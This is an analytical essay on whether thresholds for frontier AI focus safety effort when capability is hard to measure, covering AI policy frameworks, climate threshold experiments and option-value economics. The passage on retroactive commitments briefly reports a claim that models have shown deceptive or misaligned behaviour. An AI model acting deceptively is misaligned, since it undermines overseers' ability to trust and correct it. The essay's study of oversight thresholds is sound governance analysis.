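# Do capability thresholds for frontier AI focus effort when they are hard to measure?

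## What a threshold is and what it would mean for one to focus effort

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies and governments have tried to prepare for the harm such models could do by setting thresholds, which are points at which a developer takes on new obligations. A model might cross a threshold when it takes more than a certain amount of computation to train, or when it can give an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Its developer must then report to a regulator, run more tests, guard the model more closely, or stop. A company usually publishes its own thresholds in a safety framework, a document that names each one and the company's response to it.

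People who favour thresholds expect them to concentrate money, staff and oversight where the danger is. That is harder to accept for an AI model than for a speed limit. Drivers can check their speed on a dial, but it may be impossible to say exactly how capable a model is, when it will reach the threshold, or whether anyone could undo the harm afterwards.

Every threshold has a quantity that somebody measures, a cutoff on that quantity, and a consequence for whatever passes the cutoff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, gives nearly this definition, and one of its examples comes from American banking law. The quantity is a bank's total assets, the cutoff is $250 billion, and the consequence is closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Debate tends to focus on the cutoff, perhaps because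 it is a number, but a threshold can also fail because passing it has no consequence or because the quantity is hard to measure. A bank's assets appear in its accounts, but there is no comparable record of how much a model would help a terrorist.

The quantity a threshold measures also limits what crossing it can trigger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training computation before training starts, can test a model only once it exists, and learns of its effects on the public only after release. A duty about training data would make little sense for developers who learn after release that they have crossed the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check the measurement. They cite a New York AI rule that had little visible effect because it let each company decide whether the rule applied to it.

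### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A capability threshold is a specified level of model capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A model crosses his threshold if, with its advice, a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, would have a "substantial" chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests counting more than 10 percent as substantial. The developer may then offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice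 out of it, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Karnofsky's cutoff leaves out how many people would try, so it is not a probability of disaster. A risk threshold takes that number into account, because it is a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of harm. In United States civil aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours.

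*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute, capability and risk thresholds by how easy each quantity is to measure and how closely it tracks what matters. Compute is easy to measure and known early, but it is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are poor because there are few past incidents to learn from, nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is held partly by companies and partly by intelligence services. Capability falls between compute and risk on both measures.

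So they use each type of threshold for a different purpose. Compute serves as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, capability as the main line at which safeguards must be in place, and risk as the basis for deciding where to put the capability line. To set that line, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the path from an ability (advice on pathogens, say) through an attack to deaths. It uses the model to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the accepted amount, and sets the capability threshold there. But the authors would use the estimate to inform the decision, not settle it.

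Not everyone uses the words this way. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris, warns that there are no accepted definitions. Some people count the safeguard as part of a capability threshold, and others mean only the ability.

### Triggers, ceilings and targets

Thresholds also differ in what it means to cross one. The $250 billion line for banks is a trigger, meaning that crossing it starts a duty. If a bank grows past the line and the Federal Reserve steps up its supervision, the threshold has worked. The American legal limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products is a ceiling, which nobody should cross. If a toy contains 150 parts per million, something has gone wrong. Repeated crossings are therefore strong evidence that a ceiling is failing, but they are normal for a trigger. A crossing counts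 against a trigger only if nobody notices it or nobody acts on it.

Any of the three quantities can serve as a trigger or a ceiling. The EU's compute threshold is a trigger, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a ceiling, a compute threshold at which development would pause.

AI policy often combines two kinds of threshold in one sentence, which causes much confusion. One is a trigger, a dangerous ability that calls for safeguards, and the other is a ceiling on the risk that remains after those safeguards. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", to keep risks below them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model. The Carnegie Endowment primer reprints the text. A model that could coach a bioterrorist has crossed the trigger, but if its safeguards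 hold, it remains below the ceiling. A headline that a model has "crossed a threshold" could therefore mean either that the system is working as intended by triggering safeguards or that it has failed to keep risk below the ceiling.

A target is a publicly agreed limit that many actors organise their efforts around, whether or not anyone enforces it. A familiar example is the aim of holding global warming to 1.5°C, which Benton (2023), in *Whether 1.5°C is ‘alive’ or ‘dead’*, calls a "totemic threshold". Missing a target is a failure, but the target may still be useful afterwards. Benton argues that a breach calls for a new plan. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported the climate scientist Andy Reisinger as saying that the world can pass 1.5°C and still aim to return to it, and that 1.6°C would be better than 1.7°C regardless.

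### The claim under test

Karnofsky makes the most practical case that thresholds focus effort. Under his "if-then commitments", if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary until they are. People who think X is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can both agree to this, since the second group expects to do little more than testing. The commitments give test designers something definite to test for and managers a schedule, because a company that expects X in a certain number of years can work backwards to the staff it needs now. The primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready in time for its next level. This is a company's account of itself, but it describes a specific effect.

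Thresholds suit only some dangers. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for capabilities that could plausibly lead to harm and might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage should be very large, with either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Each capability should be described precisely enough to guide a demanding test. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because a developer can install a cheap, quick safeguard as soon as the danger looks possible, without a prior commitment. The argument therefore depends heavily on lead time, since a threshold is useful for starting early on work that takes years.

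In his February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that the prospect of embarrassment can make a company do the work even if no law compels it. A company that has publicly tied safe development to a standard will try hard not to be seen falling short of it, which he calls a forcing function. After working on Anthropic's thresholds from the inside, he added the condition that the goal must be ambitious but achievable. A goal that nobody thinks the company can reach gives people little reason to hurry, and it can distort priorities and judgments of risk.

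Koessler and colleagues offer two further arguments for risk thresholds, which readers often apply to thresholds in general. One is that a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, lets a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard and divide its safety resources consistently. If capability thresholds are set without risk estimates, the threshold for persuasion and the threshold for autonomous action may sit at quite different levels of danger, and the company will divide its resources according to the thresholds rather than the danger. Koessler and colleagues also concede that a company could get the same benefit from risk estimates alone, which weakens the argument for having thresholds at all.

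Their other argument concerns motivated reasoning. A company with a finished model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, and fixing the standard beforehand stops the company from choosing one that the model passes. They acknowledge that the company can still shade its risk estimate, and it has more room to do so when the measurement is loose. Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. This seems to be the central weakness in the case for thresholds that are hard to measure.

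Bommasani and colleagues write that thresholds narrow regulatory attention to a smaller set of entities that warrant it, and spare the rest. A threshold based on compute makes that set very small, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). But a smaller set is useful only if it contains the right entities. As the California authors note, a threshold based on the number of employees could miss a small laboratory with a powerful model and catch a large firm in another industry that is only trying AI out.

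The California report also raises the basic objection to thresholds, which is that they are discrete while most risks vary continuously. A model just under a threshold is about as dangerous as one just over it, yet their developers' duties differ sharply. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross at a recognisable moment. The best reply is probably that the decisions are discrete even though the risk is not. A company releases a model or holds it back, and a regulator opens a case or doesn't, so somebody will draw a line, even if only when the decision is due.

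### Four signs of focused effort

"Focusing effort" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome unless one says what to look for. Four things are observable, at least in principle:

1. Money and staff move towards the tests and safeguards that the threshold calls for.
2. Overseers look at the right models.
3. Companies and governments expect the same line of one another.
4. Conduct changes at the crossing.

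It is hard to tell whether a threshold led a company to spend more money or hire more staff, because the company might have done so anyway. A safety team's growth during a boom is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger evidence if the new staff work on the particular safeguard that the threshold names. Such growth can also appear long before any model reaches the threshold, and it should if Karnofsky is right about lead time.

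Shared expectations matter because safeguards cost money and rivals may skip them. Karnofsky's primer allows for an escape clause that lets a developer drop its commitment if a competitor with no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. A threshold with that clause binds a developer only as far as the developer believes others will keep to something similar. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to have thresholds, but they could all keep that promise while each set a different one.

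The last sign is the most demanding. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine a commitment made in 2020 to pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or come close, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made that commitment, so the example can't show that real ones fail, but it does describe the outcome to watch for, in which an ability that once looked like an obvious stopping point arrives and work goes on as before.

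### False positives and false negatives

Overseers can misdirect scrutiny in two ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a false positive as a system or company that gets a more burdensome audit than its real risk justifies, and a false negative as one that gets less scrutiny than its danger calls for. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that compute thresholds produce both errors, because they can overload evaluators with large, benign models and miss smaller, dangerous ones.

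Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 models exist, that 10 of them are dangerous, and that an overseer has 400 staff-days to examine them.

| | No threshold | Low cutoff | High cutoff | High cutoff, poor proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 100 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Dangerous models examined | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Harmless models examined (false positives) | 90 | 31 | 6 | 10 |
| Dangerous models missed (false negatives) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
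| Staff-days per model examined | 4 | 10 | 33 | 33 |
| Share of staff-days on dangerous models | 10% | 23% | 50% | 17% |

Without a threshold, the overseer examines every model but has only four days for each. If a proper examination takes thirty days, the low cutoff does not leave enough time either. The high cutoff does, but four dangerous models then go unexamined. Which column is best depends on how long a useful examination takes and how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model.

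The last column shows what can go wrong when the quantity is hard to measure. Most of the overseer's effort goes to harmless models, and eight of the ten dangerous ones go unexamined. From outside, effort looks as concentrated as it does under the high cutoff with a good proxy, because the overseer examines the same number of models and spends as long on each.

One remedy is a safety margin, the distance between the level at which action starts and the level believed to be dangerous. Karnofsky's primer creates one by using tests that are easier than the real task. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to guide an amateur through making a weapon, so a failed test is reassuring, provided the testers have worked hard at elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A passed test is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. The margin therefore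 reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and as models improve, more of them pass the easy tests and the overseer's list of flagged models grows.

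## Whether people coordinate around an uncertain limit: theory and laboratory games

Parties who distrust one another may still keep to the same limit if it is conspicuous enough. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When each side wants to match the other but can't rely on the other's word, both look for an option that stands out, called a focal point, and each expects the other to do the same. For example, two armies that would rather fight a limited war than a total one are more likely to halt at a river than at an arbitrary line across a field. Each army only has to believe that the other has noticed the river too and that both would recognise a crossing.

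Round numbers and equal shares can work the same way. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten players try to collect 150 poker chips to avoid a loss. In advance, 83 percent of the players proposed a total of exactly 150, and more than half then contributed exactly 15, an equal share.

With a focal point, people know what to expect of one another, but they can still gain by doing less than their share. Economists have studied this incentive mostly with climate change in mind, because warming may pass a tipping point that nobody can locate precisely. The results should carry over to other dangers with the same structure; Barrett and Dannenberg didn't mention the climate to their players.

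### Why a known threshold can enforce itself

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) begins with a game that Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot. If the pot holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever money they have left. Otherwise, each player has a 90 percent chance of losing all of that money.

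Suppose everyone plans to pay in €20 and keep €20. A player who pays nothing instead leaves the pot at €100 and has only a 10 percent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Each player therefore does better by paying, provided the others pay. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, because no single player can fill the pot. The players all prefer the first equilibrium and only have to settle on it together, which makes this a coordination game.

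Barrett argues that treaties are very good at solving coordination games. If the six players sign a treaty to pay €20 each and one withdraws, the remaining five can do no better than to pay €84 between them, which leaves them with €23.20 each. The player who left must either pay the missing €36 or face the likely loss, and can expect to end up with €4 either way. Since no player gains by leaving, the treaty doesn't need to be enforced.

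Even when countries know where the threshold is, they will avoid crossing it only if the loss would be large compared with the cost of avoiding it. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must cut emissions by 600 units in total, or 30 each, to avoid a catastrophe. A country that cuts q units pays a cost of q²/2, and every unit that any country cuts brings each country a benefit of 1 by slowing gradual warming. Leaving the catastrophe aside, a country that thinks only of itself would cut 1 unit, and cutting 30 instead would leave it 420.5 worse off. It therefore does its share only if the catastrophe would cost it at least that much.

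Together, however, the 20 countries would do best to cut 20 units each even without a catastrophe to avoid, because each country's cuts benefit the other 19. If they all cut 30 units instead, each loses only 50 on balance. If the catastrophe would cost each country between 50 and 420.5, they therefore face a prisoners' dilemma, in which all would be better off if they avoided it together but each does better by leaving the work to the others. Countries can thus fail to avoid a catastrophe even when they all know where the threshold is.

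Barrett then makes the threshold uncertain. If everyone knows that cuts must total 600 to avoid the catastrophe, a country that lets the total slip to 599 brings the whole loss on itself. If the threshold could lie anywhere across a wide range, the same slip saves the country the full cost of the unit it didn't cut and makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. Free-riding, or relying on others to bear the cost, becomes attractive again. Barrett shows that uncertainty can also make it worthwhile for the countries together to cut more, as insurance in case avoiding the catastrophe takes larger cuts than expected. The countries may therefore end up cutting less even though they would collectively prefer to cut more.

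Uncertainty about the size of the damage has no such effect in his model. If the loss might be 400 or 600, countries that care about the average loss treat it as 500, and the sharp drop at the threshold still deters them.

### A worked example

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) uses a game in which ten players each start with ten cheap chips worth €0.10 each and ten expensive chips worth €1 each. Players can contribute chips to the group or cash them in at the end. Every contributed chip pays each player €0.05. If the total number of contributed chips falls short of a threshold, every player loses €15. The group has only 100 cheap chips, so it can't be safe without contributing expensive ones.

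If the threshold is exactly 150 chips and all ten players contribute 15, each ends up with €12.50. If one of them contributes nothing, the group collects 135 chips, the loss occurs, and the free rider ends up with €2.75. Withholding even one expensive chip saves the player €0.95 (the €1 less the €0.05 the chip would have paid back) but costs €15.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. The group does best by contributing all 200 chips, which removes the danger and leaves each player with €10. But if one player contributes nothing while the other nine contribute everything, the total is 180. That leaves a 20 percent chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €3, and the free rider finishes with €17 on average. If everyone reasons this way and nobody contributes, each player ends with a net loss of €4, which is deducted from a separate €20 that the experimenters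 provide.

The width of the range determines which of these situations the players are in. While the total is inside the range, each extra chip reduces the chance of the loss by one divided by the width. The table below shows what one more €1 chip is worth, including the €0.05 it pays to everybody.

| Where the threshold lies | Worth to the player who contributes the chip | Worth to the whole group |
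|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 (the last chip needed) | €15.05 | €150.50 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €5.50 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 |

The chip costs only €1, so the group gains from it in every row, but the player who pays for it gains only in the first two. In general, contributing is in a player's own interest if the width of the range is no more than X / (c − b), where X is the loss, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is what the chip pays back to each player. Here that is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the dividing line. Contributing is therefore in a player's own interest when the range is 10 chips wide, but not when it is 20.

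### What players did

In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which Barrett describes, players knew the threshold was €120 and avoiding the loss was an equilibrium, yet only five of ten groups reached it. Barrett attributes this mainly to a ban on communication. The later experiments let players announce proposals for the group total, and groups with a known threshold then did much better.

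In their 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg tested uncertainty about the threshold separately from uncertainty about the damage. The 400 students played in 40 groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the chip game. Each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution, saw everyone else's proposals and pledges, and then decided what to contribute. The proposals and pledges were not binding.

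With a known threshold of 150 and a known loss of €15, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one player contributed far less than pledged. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. With both kinds of uncertainty, seven groups had no chance, and the best of the other three had a 20 percent chance. A spinning wheel then set the threshold for the four groups that still had a chance, and none of them had contributed enough.

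Players who didn't know the threshold proposed, if anything, more than those who did, with an average suggested group total of 166 chips against 152. They also pledged slightly more. But their groups then contributed 77 chips on average, about half as much as groups that knew the threshold. When the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent of players contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent when it was known. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had used proposals to encourage others to contribute, and that a figure below 200 seemed more believable.

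The 2014 experiment tested the dividing line. Barrett and Dannenberg reused their earlier results for the known threshold and the widest range, and ran three new versions with ranges in between, again with ten groups of ten students in each.

| Where the threshold lies | Average total proposed | Average total contributed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least their pledge |
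|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Contributions fall sharply between the second row and the third, as the theory predicts. The six groups in the second row that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had a chance of between 30 and 80 percent. In the third row, no group had any chance of avoiding the loss. The group that contributed most gave 139 chips, one short of the amount at which contributions would have begun to help.

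The theory was less accurate about how much people would give. It predicts that players on the bad side of the dividing line will contribute nothing, but many contributed their ten cheap chips and some contributed more. People seem willing to cooperate when it costs little, but that wasn't enough in this game because only the expensive chips could prevent the loss.

The results most relevant to whether a shared line can organise behaviour come from the players with a range of 140 to 160. Most of them easily agreed on 160, the top of the range, which divides evenly into 16 chips each and leaves a full safety margin. Of these players, 69 percent proposed 160 and 64 percent pledged 16 chips, but only a third contributed 16.

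The results also suggest that measurement may have to improve a lot before it prevents catastrophe. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised average contributions by half, but no group avoided catastrophe. Narrowing it by another 10 chips let groups succeed often. This pattern is partly due to the game's design, in which catastrophe is all or nothing. If harm came in degrees, the extra contributions would have reduced it.

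### When nobody knows the odds

Players in these games knew that every value in the range was equally likely. No one, including AI developers, knows how likely a danger is to begin at any given level of capability. Economists call this ambiguity, as distinct from risk, where the odds are known.

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, compared the two in a version of the Milinski game. They had 180 students play in groups of six, each with €40 and ten rounds to contribute. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. One third of the groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another third knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the remaining groups, the experimenters had a participant in another room spread 52 balls over the 13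 values however they liked, without being told what the balls were for. A ball drawn from that set at the end determined the threshold, so even the experimenters didn't know the odds during play.

All ten groups with a known threshold reached €120, seven of them exactly. When the threshold was uncertain, groups that knew the odds contributed €101 on average, and groups that didn't know them contributed €83. Contributions also varied more among the groups that didn't know the odds, ranging from €26 to €118.

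The groups that knew the odds contributed €101 on average, which was close to the best collective choice. Dannenberg and colleagues calculate that, with a threshold that could be as high as €240, a group does best to contribute about €100 and accept a better-than-even chance of losing. Purely selfish players should have contributed €40 at most. This result is much milder than the collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, and it suggests that uncertainty doesn't always destroy cooperation. The players here could build trust over ten rounds, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose their contributions once. The evidence that ambiguity is worse than risk is weaker than the averages suggest. Dannenberg and colleagues report that both uncertain conditions differ significantly from the certain one, but they don't report a significant difference between the average contributions of the two.

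Players' early contributions predicted the outcome better than their proposals did. Under ambiguity, a group's average proposal had no significant correlation with what it later contributed (0.24), while its first-round contributions had a strong one (0.78). The group that finished with €26 had started with €6, and the one that finished with €118 had started with €14. Players can learn more from others' payments than from their proposals, because even a €2 payment costs something and a proposal is free. The correlation doesn't prove that early payments caused later ones, because a group with generous members will pay more in every round. But the players' own explanations support a causal link. Under ambiguity, 40 percent said they had contributed less than planned because others contributed little, compared with 3 percent when the threshold was known.

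People who give when others give are called conditional cooperators. In these games, conditional cooperation helped groups that started well and hurt groups that started badly. The escape clause in Karnofsky's if-then commitments follows the same principle by releasing a developer if an uncommitted rival is about to overtake it. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent of a first-round payment is probably spending that rivals can see, such as hiring a security team before any model needs one. Publishing a safety framework is closer to making a proposal, unless the developer would lose something by breaking it.

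### Setting a target and then acting

Here, a target is the total a group agrees to aim for. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) examined whether targets work better when players judge one another's behaviour, in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. Their experiment imitates the Paris climate agreement, under which countries make their own pledges and then review each other's progress.

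The experiment used 39 groups of five students. Each player had 20 chips, 5 cheap and 15 expensive, and a group had to contribute more than 50 chips to have any chance of avoiding a loss of €20 per player. The chance rose steadily to 100 percent when the group contributed all 100 chips. Each additional expensive chip was worth only €0.45 to the player who contributed it, so the game was a prisoners' dilemma throughout. Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. They then made individual pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

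In all four versions, targets exceeded pledges, which exceeded contributions. Sorting the groups by result shows that the target was only weakly related to the result.

| Chips contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average sum of pledges | Average number of free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 94 | 91 | 0.09 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91 | 85 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85 | 75 | 1.66 |

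The groups that were certain to suffer the loss had aimed for 85 chips, only 9 fewer than the target of the groups that did best. The two sets of groups differed far more in their number of free riders, defined as players who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. Once one or two free riders appeared, the conditional cooperators cut back too. An ambitious target looks more like a precondition for success than a cause of it. Groups that aimed for the full 100 chips contributed 70 on average, compared with 59 for the others, but groups with high hopes and high pledges sometimes contributed very little. Low pledges almost always led to low contributions.

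Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when they knew they would be graded after the pledges or at the end. Contributions rose most, by 19 percent, when the grades came at the end, and the average chance of the loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. The difference narrowly misses the usual standards of statistical significance, though it would be a valuable improvement if real. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review may help a little and does no harm.

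Players who graded each other straight after the pledges gave higher grades for bigger pledges, because they had nothing else to judge. Players who graded halfway through ignored pledges and looked at contributions. At the end, a bigger pledge lowered a player's grade for any given contribution, presumably because it made the shortfall more obvious. Like the first group, anyone who grades AI companies on their published frameworks before a dangerous model exists has only pledges to judge.

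### From poker chips to rival developers

The experimental evidence is consistent but narrow. Dannenberg was an author of all four studies that followed the Milinski game, and all four used students at the same laboratory in Magdeburg, Germany. The sharp fall in cooperation between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20 comes from comparing ten groups at each range. The direction of the effect is believable because the theory predicted it, but the particular widths mean nothing outside the game.

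The games' small number of players is less of a problem for AI than for climate change, because only a few companies can train frontier models, and free-riding in Barrett's model gets worse as the number of countries grows. A more serious difference is that the players in the games are equal, whereas one AI company may be well ahead of the rest, and then its restraint matters more than anyone else's. The games also add up everybody's contributions, so a player who gives more can make up for one who gives less. If a single developer could cause a catastrophe alone, the others' caution wouldn't make up for its carelessness.

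The games might be too pessimistic because their stakes were low. The width of uncertainty that players can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss, so if missing the threshold had cost each player €95 instead of €15, even a range from 100 to 200 would in theory have been narrow enough for them to coordinate. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone might therefore argue that every developer has reason to hold back, however uncertain the threshold. Barrett considers a similar argument about climate change, that if the possible loss were effectively infinite, every country should act whatever the others did.

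The problem with this argument is that decision-makers respond to the loss they count, which may be smaller than the total harm. A company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, and the public would bear the rest. An executive who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will also expect a smaller loss, and is hard to prove wrong when the threshold is uncertain. The size of the possible harm is therefore a good reason to want restraint, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular company will show it.

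The games are probably too optimistic about cooperation, because no player in any of them profits by pushing the group over the threshold. An AI developer might, since the abilities that make a model dangerous may also make it valuable, and the first company to have them could take customers from its rivals. In the chip game with a threshold known to be exactly 150, a player who contributes 15 chips ends up with €12.50 and one who contributes nothing ends up with €2.75. A prize of more than €9.75 for tipping the group over the threshold would therefore make it worth doing, and cooperation would break down even though everyone knows exactly where the threshold is. I think this reward for crossing is the most important thing missing from the experiments when they are applied to rival developers.

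Other features of the laboratory games have the opposite effect. Players were anonymous, known only by letters or made-up names, and would never deal with one another again as the same group. Companies have reputations, employees and customers. Karnofsky's argument that fear of embarrassment can force a company to do its safety work depends on these, so grades from anonymous strangers test it only weakly. On the other hand, the players saw exactly how many chips each person contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries express their climate pledges in different units, which makes it hard to tell who is doing their share. The sixteen companies that signed up in Seoul have the same problem, because each sets its own thresholds and outsiders see only part of what each spends on safety.

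In all these games, nature or a spinning wheel sets the threshold, and the only penalty for missing it is the disaster itself. Governments can also create thresholds. Barrett suggests attaching a man-made penalty to conduct that everyone can observe, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with trade restrictions. A compute threshold with a legal penalty works the same way. Nobody knows whether danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, but a developer can know when its model passes that number, and the fine for ignoring the resulting duties stays the same even if scientists disagree about the danger.

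A capability threshold only partly has this advantage. A regulator can fix the wording of the threshold and the size of the penalty, but if tests can place a model only within a broad range, the developer's risk of a penalty again rises gradually rather than jumping at the threshold. Each small increase in capability brings its full commercial value and only slightly raises the chance that a test will place the model over the threshold. The regulator can compensate with a larger penalty or a more precise test. By the arithmetic of the chip game, a test ten times as uncertain needs a penalty ten times as large to deter the same step.

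## How irreversible harm changes where a threshold should sit

Players in the laboratory games could not choose the threshold, and they had to act before they learned anything more about it. A regulator or an AI company chooses the level at which its own duties start and can usually expect to know more in a year. If it can correct its mistakes, it can set the threshold at its best guess of where danger begins and move it later, but that guess is too high if a mistake would be permanent. Economists studying the destruction of natural land explained why in the 1970s.

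### The value of waiting

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who doesn't know what the forests will be worth to future residents might use an average estimate and build the road if its benefits exceed its costs. Henry proved that planners who do this take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar argument for postponing development. A planner who waits can still build the road next year, but once it is built, nothing learned afterwards can save the forest. Economists call the value of being able to use such knowledge "option value".

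Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value for a choice over two periods. It is the expected result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the result of making the same choice using only averages, and it is never negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can publish a model's weights this year or next. Publishing this year brings an extra $10 million. From next year on, the published model brings $100 million if it is harmless and does $300 million of damage if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 20 percent, and a year of research will show whether it is.

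- Publishing now is worth 10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = $30 million.
- Never publishing is worth nothing.
- Waiting, and then publishing only if the model is harmless, is worth 0.8 × 100 = $80 million.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the first two and recommends publishing, but waiting is worth $50 million more. The option value of waiting is $60 million, a 20 percent chance of avoiding a loss multiplied by the $300 million at stake.

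With the same numbers, a company that ignores the possibility of learning more by waiting should publish whenever the chance of danger is below 27.5 percent. If it takes that possibility into account, it should publish at once only when the chance is below 3.3 percent, because only then is the expected damage smaller than the $10 million it gives up by waiting. Accounting for learning therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of about eight, even though the model's danger and the company's caution are unchanged.

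This depends on the research being informative. If a year's work would expose only half of dangerous models, the cutoff rises to 6.7 percent. If it would expose only one in ten, waiting is no longer worthwhile and the cutoff returns to 27.5 percent. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis likewise requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Poor measurement is therefore a reason to wait only if somebody is improving the tests.

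Whether to wait also depends on how much the delay costs. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states that a business should invest now only when deferring costs more than the expected value of waiting for information. If publishing this year brought an extra $70 million instead of $10 million, the company in the example should publish now despite the 20 percent chance of danger.

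### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. A disaster would harm every sector using the new technology, and some of them couldn't switch back to the old one. The damage would be greater the more the new technology had improved.

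Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. A sector should switch to the new technology when its yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back, multiplied by the lasting damage from being stuck. Sectors where that damage would be small should switch first.

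In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage in each sector would be one to five times that sector's output. The table applies their formula to two rates of improvement.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Best share of sectors using the technology if it improves 0.6 points a year faster than the old one | Best share if it improves 1.8 points a year faster |
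|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

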